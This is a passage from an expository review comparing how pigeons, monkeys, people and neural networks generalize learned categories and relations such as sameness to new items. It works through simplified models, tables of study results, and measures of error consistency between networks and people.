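| Two macaques, 2018 | None on individual items | Drop, but above chance | Weak transfer |
| Seven pigeons | Food for either choice | 64%, 64% and 81% | 32% to 47% |

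So the apparent similarity between macaques and people depended on the feedback. Only two monkeys and seven pigeons took the tests without feedback, so the exact size of the animals' drop in performance is uncertain, but neither species matched people.

Human transfer has limits too, and a rule that carries over to new discs doesn't necessarily carry over to sounds. Edmunds and colleagues trained students on pictures of a line inside a box, where the line varied in length and vertical position. The students then sorted tones that varied in duration and pitch into the same categories. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used a rule that required both dimensions, such as "short and high up". Students who had trained on the pictures did no better with the tones than students who had not.

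### The same distance, but different kinds of novelty

The pigeons' results seem to contradict each other. They should have learned the rule-based task faster if they used a rule, but association alone doesn't obviously explain why one group transferred and the other didn't.

The coordinates of Qadri and colleagues' discs help resolve this. In the rule-based task, typical members had values of about 36 in one category and 64 in the other on the relevant dimension, in both training and the test. Only the irrelevant dimension changed, from about 23 to about 78. In the information-integration task, typical training members had values on the two dimensions of 21 and 40 in one category, and 40 and 21 in the other. In the test, these values rose to 60 and 79 in the first category, and 79 and 60 in the second. Both sets of test discs were about 55 units from the training discs on the chart, but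 only the rule-based test kept familiar values on the relevant dimension.

Whether this helps depends on what the associations attach to. In one version of an associative model, they attach to whole discs, each a particular combination of width and tilt. In another, width and tilt have separate associations, which the learner adds up.

A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose a learner has seen one typical disc from each category, and each association it learned spreads to other values along a bell-shaped curve, exp(−d²/800), where d is the distance from the trained value. At a distance of 20, 61% of the association remains. The table gives the evidence for the correct category minus the evidence for the wrong one.

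| Associations attach to | Task | Trained region | New region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole discs | Rule-based | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Whole discs | Information-integration | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Width and tilt separately | Rule-based | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Width and tilt separately | Information-integration | 0.75 | −0.34 |

When generalization is based on whole discs, the two tasks give the same results because one is a rotation of the other, and almost nothing transfers to the new region. When it is based on each dimension separately, the rule-based category transfers completely, but in the information-integration task the evidence favors the wrong category. For example, a test disc with values of 60 and 79 belongs with the training disc at 21 and 40. Its first value, 60, is closer to 40 than to 21, and 40 on that dimension indicated the other category. Its second value, 79, is too far from both trained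 values to add much.

A learner that treats the dimensions separately could therefore transfer in one task and fail in the other without using a rule. Separate dimensions would also explain why all four pigeons in the information-integration task scored below 50%, although only one score was low enough to rule out guessing.

Such a learner learns the rule-based task only slightly faster than the other. Qadri and colleagues trained 10,000 simulated learners of this kind on each task. The learners took an average of 60.6 sessions on the rule-based task and 61.5 on the other, a difference too small to detect in an experiment with a few birds.

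### Ten small clusters

Qadri and colleagues then tested the same seven pigeons on ten small clusters of discs scattered over the rest of the chart, with ten trials per cluster. All seven birds scored above chance overall, between 61% and 86%. The success of the birds from the information-integration task was surprising because they had failed the first test.

The birds' answers to individual clusters were more informative than their overall scores. If an animal follows a rule such as "wide bars go with red", discs far from the boundary should be the easiest. One of the three birds in the rule-based task showed this pattern, but the other two did better near the boundary, as if what they had learned weakened with distance from the trained values.

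The four birds from the information-integration task agreed on how to sort six of the ten clusters. Five of these were fairly close to the training discs. The sixth, with values of about 95 and 45, lay beyond one training category and on the opposite side of the chart from the other, yet the birds assigned it to the more distant category. One bird did so on nine trials out of ten. A learner that treats each dimension separately would do the same, because 45 is close to a value that had indicated the distant category and 95 is too far from any trained value to have much influence.

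The researchers compared four models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

- A prototype model fitted worst for all seven birds. The line halfway between the two category averages is the intended boundary in both tasks, so this model cannot explain why only one of them transferred.
- A model with a flexible curved boundary fitted best for two birds from the information-integration task.
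- The model with separate dimensions fitted best for the other two birds from that task.
- The model with whole discs fitted best for all three birds from the rule-based task.

The last result is weaker evidence for the whole-disc model than it appears. To fit the birds' answers, the model had to let learning spread about 1.4 to 2.8 times as far along one dimension as along the other, which made it behave more like the model with separate dimensions. In further simulations, a similar imbalance made the two tasks differ in difficulty, a difference that pigeons don't show.

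Qadri and colleagues tentatively conclude that pigeons learn both tasks by association, with separate representations of width and tilt. They agree with Turner and Wasserman that pigeons show no sign of a human-like rule system in these tasks, so the remaining disagreement is about the form of the associations. Tilt is also circular, so bars at 4° and 173° look almost alike even though they are at opposite ends of the scale. This similarity could explain some of the odd answers, but not all of them.

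### Neural networks far from their training data

The bell curve in the pigeon models makes associations fade with distance, but many neural networks have no such built-in fading. A common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. As an input moves farther in one direction, each unit in a network of ReLUs eventually either stays at zero or grows linearly. The category scores then also change linearly, and the category whose score grows fastest gets an increasing share of the probability.

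As an input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, a ReLU network's output eventually follows a straight line. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that this makes ReLU classifiers almost certain about nearly all inputs that lie far enough from the training data. The same property affects networks that predict quantities. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021), by Xu and colleagues, shows that a simple ReLU network can extend a straight-line relation correctly beyond its training range, given suitable training data, but fails with most curved relations. If it has learned y = x² for x between −1 and 1, its predictions continue as straight lines outside that range.

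These results concern inputs that can grow without limit, whereas the pixels in a photograph have a maximum brightness. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied complex inputs such as distorted images. As the images became less like the training data, the networks' outputs often drifted toward a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with two equally common categories, that guess would be 50% for each. So a network can become overconfident or noncommittal outside its training range, depending on how the input differs from the training data.

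### Testing networks for rules

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapts experiments from psychology to test whether a network relies on one decisive feature or on overall similarity to its training examples. In the paper's illustration, objects vary in color and shape, but color alone determines whether they are labeled "dax" (green) or "fep" (purple). The test item is always a green circle, but the training items differ between three conditions.

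| Condition | Labeled "dax" | Labeled "fep" | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond | Purple circle | Depends on the feature it prefers | Depends on the feature it prefers |
| Zero-shot | Green diamond | Purple diamond | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond | Purple diamond, purple circle | Dax | Undecided |

In the cue-conflict condition, color and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows which one the learner prefers. In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen a circle. Color is the only feature the test item shares with any training item, so both kinds of learner should answer "dax".

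The partial-exposure condition adds a purple circle. For a rule learner, this confirms that shape is irrelevant, because both diamonds and circles can be "fep". An exemplar learner now remembers a "fep" that matches the test item in shape, just as the "dax" matches it in color. If each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.2, the exemplar formula from the previous section gives "dax" a probability of 0.83 in the zero-shot condition and 0.45 with partial exposure.

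Dasgupta and colleagues measure exemplar bias as accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy with partial exposure. It is 0 for a learner that uses only the rule. They checked the measure on simple models whose behavior they knew in advance. Exemplar bias was zero for a linear classifier, high for a method that judges by similarity to training points, and in between for small neural networks.

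They then trained a small recurrent network, a type common before transformers, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". The network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly in the zero-shot condition and 30% with partial exposure, so its exemplar bias was 0.54. In the cue-conflict condition it scored only 20%, because the presence of one word was easier to learn than the sentiment of a whole review. Its reliance on that easier feature accounts for part of the drop with partial exposure.

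Image networks trained on photographs of celebrities had the same tendency, even after the researchers allowed for how easy each feature was to learn. In one case, a network learned to tell men from women without seeing any blond men. It classified 75% of blond men correctly when its training data contained no blond people at all, but 60% when the data included correctly labeled pictures of blond women.

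The correlation between hair color and sex in the training data cannot fully explain this drop. When the researchers built other training sets with the same correlation but a different mix of feature combinations, the drop largely disappeared. An engineer who checks only how strongly an irrelevant feature correlates with the label could therefore miss the problem.

The rule-based transfer test in the animal experiments resembles the zero-shot condition, because the irrelevant dimension takes a value the learner has never seen while the relevant one stays familiar. Rule learners and exemplar learners can both pass such a test, so success does not prove that a pigeon or a person used a rule. A stricter test would add training discs from the new region, but only from one of the two categories.

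### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

These networks learned by changing their weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. A transformer can also learn a category from labeled examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which they call in-context learning. The two kinds of learning can lead to different answers about the same new case.

Chan and colleagues applied the partial-exposure test to in-weights and in-context learning in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022). In small transformers trained on artificial data, in-weights learning was more rule-based, while in-context learning was largely exemplar-based. But in language models trained on ordinary text, in-context learning was substantially rule-based, and more so in larger models.

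The researchers suspected that language encourages rule-based generalization because the answer often depends on only a few words in a sentence. They tested this by training small transformers on artificial data in which only a few features mattered. As predicted, the models then generalized from their prompts in a more rule-based way. So whether a transformer treats examples as instances of a rule depends partly on its earlier training. The study also found that in-weights learning was rule-based, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues had found an exemplar bias in other networks, which suggests that network design and data type matter too.

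Small transformers sometimes learn to use the examples in their prompts, then stop doing so later in training. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning*, found that the models came to rely on associations stored in their weights but still needed the correct label to appear somewhere in the prompt. The old and new strategies competed but shared some internal parts. The same network can therefore give correct answers for different reasons at two stages of training, and an engineer would need a transfer test at each stage to notice.

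In-context learning also has a trained range, which is the range of tasks the model saw in training. Goddard and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt. Models trained on functions from a narrow part of the possible range could infer only functions from that part. Once the training functions covered enough of the range, the models could infer functions from the rest of it too.

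Large language models often generalize better from facts in the prompt than from facts learned through further training. Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" could not then answer questions that required "B is A". The same models could usually reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using the same information, invented so that the model could not already know it. When the information was in the prompt, models handled several kinds of inference more flexibly, including reversals and simple logical deductions. After further training, they could still sometimes reverse facts that belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

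Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap by putting the training material in a model's prompt, having the model draw inferences from it, and adding those inferences to the training data. Models trained on the enlarged data generalized better. This method turns some cases outside the training data into training cases, so it works only if the model can first infer the right answers from the material in its prompt.

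## Do monkeys and vision networks generalize alike?

Macaques and vision networks extend many of the same categories to new pictures, and they fail on some of the same categories. They are less alike in which pictures they get wrong. In the largest experiment to compare these errors directly, monkeys' mistakes were more like people's than networks' mistakes were.

The broadest test of categories is *A battery of image classification challenges* (2026), in which Zhang and colleagues compare three macaques with people and seven neural networks. They trained the monkeys on 26 tasks, counting subtasks, over about 315,000 trials.

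### Dragging pictures into boxes

The researchers attached a touchscreen to each monkey's cage. When the monkey touched a red dot, a picture appeared with two gray boxes, one for each category, and the monkey dragged the picture into a box. The screen then showed the picture in the correct place, and a correct choice earned juice. The monkeys had to work out each rule from this feedback. Dragging took more than half a second, which the researchers hoped would discourage impulsive answers.

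The three monkeys first learned to sort 96 grayscale photographs of things cut out from their backgrounds as animate or inanimate. At about 760 trials a day, all three beat chance on the first day and reached about 90% accuracy within four to six days. They did worst on unusual cases, such as a roast chicken, which the researchers counted as inanimate, and a coiled snake. The monkeys learned five more rules about as quickly, including natural versus man-made and mammals versus reptiles and amphibians. They also sorted new cutouts well the first time they saw them.

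For a harder test, the researchers used color photographs from a large public collection. The monkeys trained on 100 photographs per rule and then saw each of the remaining photographs once. Some of these showed kinds of things that had appeared in training, such as dogs, and others showed new kinds.

| Rule | Kinds of thing | Photographs, including 100 for training |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 373 | 3,683 |
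| Natural or man-made | 230 | 1,915 |
| Mammal or other animal | 143 | 1,668 |

The monkeys sorted 75% to 93% of the new photographs correctly and did about as well with new kinds as with familiar ones. The exception was fish, which they often failed to treat as animate.

This test of new kinds is much larger than those in earlier animal experiments, but the monkeys had already learned each rule with the gray cutouts before they trained on the 100 photographs. Each test photograph appeared only once, but any feedback on one spider could have helped the monkeys with the next.

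### Which explanations do the controls rule out?

A monkey could pass these tests by relying on a single feature, such as faces for "animate" or fur for "mammal", so the researchers showed the monkeys pictures that lacked one feature or another.

| Pictures | Rule | What they lacked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons and silhouettes | Animate or inanimate | Natural texture; in silhouettes, also faces and other inner details | 73–88% |
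| Gray photographs | Natural or man-made | Color | 81–91% |
| Photographs with distorted texture | Mammal or other animal | Normal fur | 70–80% |
| Texforms | Animate or inanimate | Recognizable objects | Chance |

The monkeys' success with the first three sets means they did not depend entirely on texture, faces, color or fur. Texforms are synthetic images that keep the medium-scale texture of a photographed object but make the object unrecognizable. People can often still tell whether the original was animate, but the monkeys could not, so this texture alone was not enough for them.

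With training, the monkeys slowly learned to sort texforms too, and two of the three then sorted new ones well. These two could evidently see a difference between animate and inanimate texforms, but training with photographs had not led them to use it.

The controls do not rule out other visual cues. Silhouettes, for example, keep the curved contours that macaques can use to recognize animate things, and a monkey that combined several cues could have passed every test. The tests therefore cannot settle Wang's question of whether the monkeys understood what it means to be alive or had only learned to separate visual patterns.

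Zhang and colleagues also used two sets of pseudocategories. In one, they assigned each of 96 pictures to a box at random. In the other, they assigned each of 32 kinds of thing to a box at random, so that all horses, for instance, went in the same box. The monkeys learned both sets, but more slowly than they had learned the real rules. They also did worse on new pictures of the 32 kinds than on new pictures in the real tasks, although they only had to put a new horse where the old horses had gone.

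The researchers concluded that similarity to remembered pictures could not fully explain how the monkeys sorted new ones. The result is strong evidence that the monkeys did not simply copy the answer for the most similar picture they remembered, but it is weaker evidence against exemplar theory, in which every remembered picture influences the choice.

Suppose a new picture of a horse has a similarity of 0.5 to each of three remembered horses, 0.2 to each of 12 other animals and 0.02 to each of 48 objects. Under the animate rule, all 15 animals count toward the right answer, and its probability under the exemplar formula is 3.9/4.86, or 0.80. If a random grouping puts half of the other animals and half of the objects in the opposite box, the probability falls to 3.18/4.86, or 0.65. For an unfamiliar kind of animal, with a similarity of 0.2 to each of the 15 animals, the probability under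 the animate rule is still 0.76. An exemplar learner could therefore transfer poorly with random groupings but, under the animate rule, do almost as well with new kinds as with familiar ones.

### Fire, water, East and West

The researchers then looked for rules that the monkeys could not extend to new pictures. They trained the monkeys for up to six days per rule on 90 to 120 pictures, then tested them on a similar number of new ones.

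| Rule | Monkeys, last day of training | Monkeys, new pictures | Vision networks, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor or indoor scene | 91% | Well above chance | Well above chance |
| Big or small object (two picture sets) | 94% and 93% | Well above chance | Well above chance |
| Related to fire or to water | 77% | 46–64% | 53–75% |
| From Western or Eastern culture | 88% | Chance | 46–60% |

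An object counted as "big" if it was bigger than a chair in real life, whatever the size of the picture. The fire pictures included stoves, cigarettes and fire trucks, and the water pictures included hoses, bathtubs and paddles, but none showed fire or water itself. The cultural pictures included crowns, donuts and violins, as well as lanterns, dumplings and chopsticks.

The monkeys reached 88% accuracy on the cultural training pictures but performed at chance on new ones. Like the pigeons trained on images of breast masses, they had apparently memorized the pictures. People sorted new pictures almost perfectly under every rule.

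To test the networks, the researchers ran each picture through a trained network, recorded the activity of a late layer and condensed it into 20 numbers, M. They then fitted a simple classifier to the same training pictures that the monkeys had seen:

P(category 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · M + b))).

Only the weights w and the constant b depended on the rule, while the network's features stayed fixed, much as Soto and Wasserman propose for pigeons' vision.

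Five of the networks had trained on images alone. AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer had learned to name the objects in ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, and DINO had learned from unlabeled images. The other two, CLIP and SigLIP 2, had learned to match images with text. CLIP scored above chance on both the fire-and-water and cultural rules, and did better on them than the image-only networks.

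The researchers used only the part of CLIP that processes images, so it received no text during the test. The text must have changed its visual features during training. For instance, captions for pictures of lanterns and dumplings may both mention China, which could lead the network to represent those pictures similarly.

Language may not fully explain CLIP's advantage, because CLIP also trained on far more images: about 400 million, each paired with text, compared with about 1.3 million in ImageNet's usual training set. Training two networks on the same images, one with captions and one without, would better isolate the effect of language.

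All seven networks are also older or simpler than current multimodal models, which combine vision with a large language model. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares such models with earlier vision-language models. On one of its two sets of scenes, the earlier models often missed relevant objects, while the multimodal models usually found them and described the scenes much as people did. Current models can also draw on what they have read about mooncakes and chopsticks, so CLIP's scores on the cultural rule are probably a poor guide to theirs.

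### The three-way comparison

The researchers next combined the results from all the tasks. They gave each learner one long list of scores, with one score per new picture. For monkeys and people, the score was the average proportion correct the first time they saw the picture. For a network, it was the probability that the fitted classifier gave to the correct category. The distance between learners a and b was

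d(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

where i runs over the pictures. The monkeys were closest to the networks trained on images alone, and people were closest to CLIP and SigLIP 2.

This distance depends on overall accuracy as well as on which pictures a learner finds hard. Suppose people score 1.0 on each of 100 pictures, monkeys 0.7, network P 0.75 and network Q 0.95. Network Q is then 0.5 from people and 2.5 from monkeys, while network P is 2.5 from people and 0.5 from monkeys. By this measure, Q resembles people and P resembles monkeys, even though each learner finds all the pictures equally hard.

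Zhang and colleagues got similar results with a correlation-based measure, which ignores overall accuracy, so accuracy is less likely to explain the whole pattern. But people were almost always right, so their scores had little of the picture-to-picture variation that a correlation depends on.

To get around this problem when comparing monkeys with people, the researchers also used reaction times. They fitted a standard decision-making model that combines accuracy and speed into one measure of how easy each picture is. Across six tasks, this measure correlated at 0.30 to 0.43 between monkeys and people. The two species therefore tended to find the same pictures hard, but most of the variation in difficulty was not shared.

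The journal *eLife* published the work with two favorable public reviews and the researchers' plans for responding to them. The researchers had not yet revised the paper.

| Reviewers' concern | Planned response |
|---|---|
| What makes a picture hard is unclear | Test whether typical members of a category are easier |
| Repeated reward for particular pictures may explain some of the learning | Test whether new pictures are easier when they resemble the repeated ones |
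| Monkeys and people may use different rules | Check whether people respond slowly to pictures that monkeys keep getting wrong |
| The link to monkeys' brain activity rests on a small, separate set of recordings | Estimate how accuracy would rise with more neurons |
| Results for networks on the control tasks would be useful | Run the networks on altered pictures and random groupings |

The planned similarity check could settle the question about exemplar theory. If the monkeys did better on new pictures that looked like training pictures, remembered examples would explain more of their success than the researchers allow. Results for networks on random groupings would show whether networks also generalize less well on these groupings than on real categories.

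Wang argues that a good model of primate vision should also reproduce how fast monkeys learn. In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) compared learning speed in people and networks. Both learned from the same 36 training images of unfamiliar computer-generated objects from three families. They went through the images six times and were tested on new images after each round. The networks, which had already trained on ImageNet, needed no more images than people did. But people could sort new images as soon as they could sort the training images, while the networks improved on the training images first and on new ones only later.

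### Categories without names

People may do better than monkeys partly because they already have words for the categories. Altschul, Jensen and Terrace (2017) tested this in *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli*, using pictures that most people cannot easily name. They showed macaques and students four pictures at once, one from each of four categories. Both groups had to touch or click all four in a fixed category order, and the pictures changed on every trial. Guessing would complete about 4% of trials.

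Three monkeys worked with photographs of birds, cats, flowers and people and completed about half of their trials. Most of the students were nearly perfect within 60 trials. Four other monkeys and the same students worked with fragments of paintings by Dalí, Gérôme, Monet and Van Gogh, each showing 1% to 2% of a canvas. These monkeys completed about a third of their trials. After 200 trials, the students were about as accurate as the monkeys.

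The students' timing changed too. With photographs, they paused and then chose all four pictures quickly, as if they had planned the whole sequence. With paintings, they paused before most choices, much as the monkeys did. Altschul and colleagues suggest that when people have no words to help them, they fall back on a way of sorting that they share with other primates.

The comparison is only suggestive because the monkeys had thousands of training trials and the students had a single session. The students might have pulled ahead again with more practice.

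AlexNet, the oldest network in the 2026 battery, was more accurate than either species on both photographs and paintings. The researchers also tested how well each of its layers could sort the pictures separately. With photographs, the share of four-picture trials completed correctly rose from 3% with the first layer to 54% with the third and 84% with the last one tested. With paintings, it rose from 1% to 33% by the third layer, then stayed at about 35%. AlexNet's later layers had learned to respond to whole objects, which helps little in telling Monet's brushwork from Van Gogh's.

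### Network layers and pigeons

Researchers have used the same method to work out how complex a feature an animal needs for a task. In *Deep Networks as Models of Human and Animal Categorization*, Love, Guest and colleagues (2017) took heart images that pigeons had learned to sort into normal and abnormal, and ran them through Inception-v3, a network trained on ordinary photographs.

The network's final layer separated the two groups, even though none of its 1,000 categories had anything to do with hearts. Its early layers and the raw image also separated them, so the pigeons did not need to recognize shapes or know anything about hearts.

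Love and colleagues predicted that both pigeons and networks would generalize poorly in such a task, because simple image properties change with color, size and lighting. Inception-v3 had serious trouble when they trained it on color images and tested it on gray ones. The pigeons that sorted breast tissue had also done worse at an unfamiliar magnification. This fits the prediction but does not prove that the birds relied on simple properties, because a feature sufficient for a task may not be the one the animal uses.

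Rats may be similar. *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats* (Vinken and Op de Beeck, 2021) found that the early and middle layers of networks were enough to account for rats' performance on object tasks.

The macaques' tasks required more than simple visual features. In the 2026 battery, simple measures of color, edges and texture gave only about 60% correct on the large photograph sets, far below the monkeys, while the late layers of every network gave more than 90%. Pigeons and rats have not been tested on the same battery, so some of the contrast between their tasks and the macaques' could come from the pictures.

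### Mistakes on individual pictures

Two learners with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) measured mistakes in detail in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*. They placed computer models of 24 objects at random angles and sizes on random backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the object. Viewers saw each picture for a tenth of a second, then chose between two objects. The researchers collected more than a million answers from 1,472 people and five macaques.

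They scored each learner by how well its pattern of difficulty matched people's. A raw correlation would be too low, because chance affects every measurement, so they divided it by a measure of reliability:

consistency = r(m, h) / √(r(m, m) · r(h, h)).

Here r(m, h) is the correlation between the learner's pattern and people's. The reliabilities, r(m, m) and r(h, h), are the correlations between two halves of the learner's data and between two halves of people's data. If r(m, h) is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the consistency is 0.71. A learner that matched the average person perfectly would score 1.

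| Pattern | Five other people | Five macaques | Most human-like network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects are easily confused | 0.94 | 0.77 | Above 0.8 |
| Which pictures of an object are hard | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Which pictures are hard against which alternative | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Networks matched people well on which objects were easy to confuse, such as camels and dogs. But they were clearly worse than macaques at predicting which pictures of a camel people would find hard to recognize. Averaging over pictures would have hidden this difference.

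The researchers tried to close the gap by making the network's input sharper in the center, as in a primate's eye, by changing the final classifier, and by training on pictures like those in the test. None of these changes helped significantly. Networks with different designs also differed from people in similar ways, sharing about 70% of the variation in those differences, while macaques shared only 39% with the networks. The networks' unusual mistakes were therefore systematic. Training the networks on different images changed those mistakes more than redesigning the networks did.

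Marmosets, small monkeys only distantly related to macaques, later showed much the same pattern. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior* (2022) reports that how hard each picture was correlated at 0.80 between marmosets and macaques, 0.77 between macaques and people, and 0.73 between marmosets and people.

These networks are now far behind the best. In 2018, the more accurate designs also made more human-like errors, but Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that a related trend has since reversed. As networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, they got better at predicting the activity of neurons in a late visual area of macaques, but beyond that point their predictions got worse. The most accurate networks also relied on different parts of an image from those that people marked as important. Training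 networks to rely on the parts people had marked improved their match to both human decisions and macaque neurons.

### Newer tests of error consistency

Recent studies usually compare mistakes with a measure called error consistency. It uses how often two learners are both right or both wrong about the same picture. Two very accurate learners will agree on most pictures simply because both are usually right, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) points out, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

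κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If both learners are 90% correct and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pictures, and κ is 0. If they agree on 90%, κ is 0.44. If they make exactly the same errors, κ is 1.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that the highest possible κ is lower when two observers differ in accuracy. A network that is 95% correct and a person who is 75% correct can agree on at most 80% of pictures, which limits κ to 0.27. This limit matters more now that networks outperform people on some distorted images.

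Standard distortions such as blur and noise are also no longer out-of-distribution for many networks, because their huge training collections already contain them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore built a test called *LAION-C* from six unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a picture out of small, unrelated pictures. They tested 19 people and dozens of models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best models matched or beat the best people, so people no longer have a general advantage with distorted pictures.

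Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared errors on distorted pictures grouped by difficulty. They measured difficulty by how much a distortion lowered people's accuracy, so a strong blur and a weak one could fall into different groups. They left out the most extreme distortions, where people performed at chance, because errors there reveal little about how anyone sees.

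Which type of network made the most human-like errors depended on how severely the images were distorted. With moderate distortions, convolutional networks, the older design, made more human-like errors than vision transformers, although the transformers were often more accurate. With severe distortions, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero under blur and noise. Averaging over all distortion levels would have hidden this reversal.

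Models trained on both images and language, such as CLIP and BLIP, were the most consistently human-like. But no model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another.

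## When does a relation such as sameness carry over to new things?

A relation such as sameness usually carries over to new items after training with many different items, and occasionally after training with only a few, if the task makes the learner compare them. An animal trained on a small set can score well on those items and still be at chance on new ones. Small language models show a related effect.

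Sameness is a relation between items, so the right answer can't be determined from one item alone. Two apples are "same" and an apple with some grapes is "different", though the apple looks identical in both pairs. In the categories discussed so far, a new item could share a useful feature with old ones, such as a patch of red or a curved outline. Even the striped discs from an untrained part of the chart kept familiar values on the dimension that mattered in the rule-based task. But a new pair of pictures may have nothing in common with the training pairs except that its two pictures match or differ. Herrnstein placed abstract relations like sameness at the top of his five levels.

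### Two tasks and a strict criterion

Anthony Wright, Jeffrey Katz and colleagues gave pigeons, rhesus monkeys and capuchin monkeys a same/different task with two pictures. A pigeon first pecked one picture 20 times. A second picture then appeared below it, along with a white rectangle. Pecking the lower picture was correct if the two matched, and pecking the rectangle was correct if they didn't. The pictures matched on half of the trials, so chance accuracy was 50%.

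In the other common task, matching-to-sample, the animal sees a sample, such as an apple, and then chooses between two pictures, such as an apple and grapes. It earns food for choosing the one that matches.

An animal can do well at matching without comparing anything. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe two ways. The animal can memorize each display as a whole pattern and learn whether to go left or right. Or it can learn separate links, such as "if the sample is an apple, choose the apple". With n pictures there are 2n(n − 1) possible displays, so two pictures give four and three give 12.

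In 1997 Wright found a way to tell the solutions apart. He trained pigeons on six of the 12 displays that can be made from cartoons of an apple, a duck and grapes. The other six contained the same cartoons in different arrangements.

| What the bird learned | Untrained displays of trained cartoons | New cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole patterns | Fails | Fails |
| Links between particular cartoons | Passes | Fails |
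| Matching | Passes | Passes |

Pigeons that pecked the sample once or not at all failed both tests, so they had memorized patterns. Pigeons that had to peck it 20 times did as well with new cartoons as with the trained ones. Colombo and Scarf suggest that showing the sample alone for 20 pecks encourages the bird to treat it as a separate thing to compare with what comes next. Another group also pecked 20 times but trained with only two pictures, and failed to transfer. Two pictures make only four patterns, which may be easy enough to memorize.

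Wright and Katz count an animal as having fully learned the concept only if it is as accurate with new items as with trained ones. If an animal scores 90% in training and 70% on new pictures, it may be using the relation on some trials and the pictures' similarity to trained ones on the rest, or it may be using similarity on every trial. Equal accuracy makes it less likely that the animal is relying on similarity.

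Full transfer is a hard criterion for pigeons to meet. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that new items usually disrupt their matching at first, regardless of what they have learned. Failure to reach full transfer is therefore weak evidence that a pigeon lacks the concept.

### Doubling the number of pictures

In an early experiment in 1983, Wright and colleagues trained pigeons for nearly 20,000 trials with 210 pictures, according to *Avian Visual Cognition*. The birds averaged over 80% on familiar pictures but only 62% on new ones.

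Wright and Katz later varied the number of pictures used to train monkeys and pigeons. The animals started with eight pictures, which form 64 pairs, eight "same" and 56 "different". Once an animal had learned these, it took a transfer test of 60 trials with new pictures, mixed in with familiar trials. The experimenters then doubled the training set and repeated the cycle, up to 128 pictures for the monkeys and 1,024 for the pigeons.

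Wright and Kelly (2017), in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*, summarize the results, along with those for two members of the crow family.

| Animals | New pictures, after training with 8 | Training pictures needed for full transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 50% (chance) | 256 |
| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | 50% (chance) | 128 |
| Clark's nutcrackers | 66% | 128 |
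| Black-billed magpies | Above chance | 128 |

Full transfer for the monkeys and pigeons meant 80% to 85% correct, the same as their accuracy in training. The monkeys therefore gained about eight points on average each time the number of pictures doubled, and the pigeons gained six or seven. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports that the nutcrackers' scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each doubling added about the same amount. If their training accuracy was also a little over 80%, the line gives scores of roughly 74% at 32 pictures and 78% at 64.

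Nutcrackers hide thousands of pine seeds and find them months later, and the researchers first suspected that this reliance on hidden food explained the birds' early advantage. Magpies rely much less on hidden food but did equally well, so *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* rejects that explanation.

Practice alone did not produce the improvement. Pigeons that kept working with the original eight pictures for just as long never transferred what they had learned to new pictures. A rhesus monkey given the same extra training did somewhat better on its second and third tests, but was back at chance on the fourth.

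Starting with a small training set can also limit how well an animal transfers later. Nakamura, Wright and colleagues (2009), in *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, started three groups of pigeons on 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures. The birds that started with 32 learned as quickly as earlier birds had learned their first eight, and they transferred better than those earlier birds did once their set had grown to 32. The groups that started with 64 and 1,024 took only somewhat longer to learn and showed full transfer immediately. Pigeons that started with 32 or 64 pictures transferred as well as monkeys did at the same set sizes.

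Much of the pigeons' apparent disadvantage therefore came from the eight pictures they started with. The effect resembles the blocking that pseudocategories caused in picture sorting.

The number of pictures needed also depends on the task. Pigeons have shown full transfer after training with only three pictures in a matching task, if they had to peck the sample 20 times, and with 24 pictures when they had to choose the one that didn't match. The 256 pictures needed in one training procedure are therefore not a fixed requirement for pigeons.

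### Similar colors and varied displays

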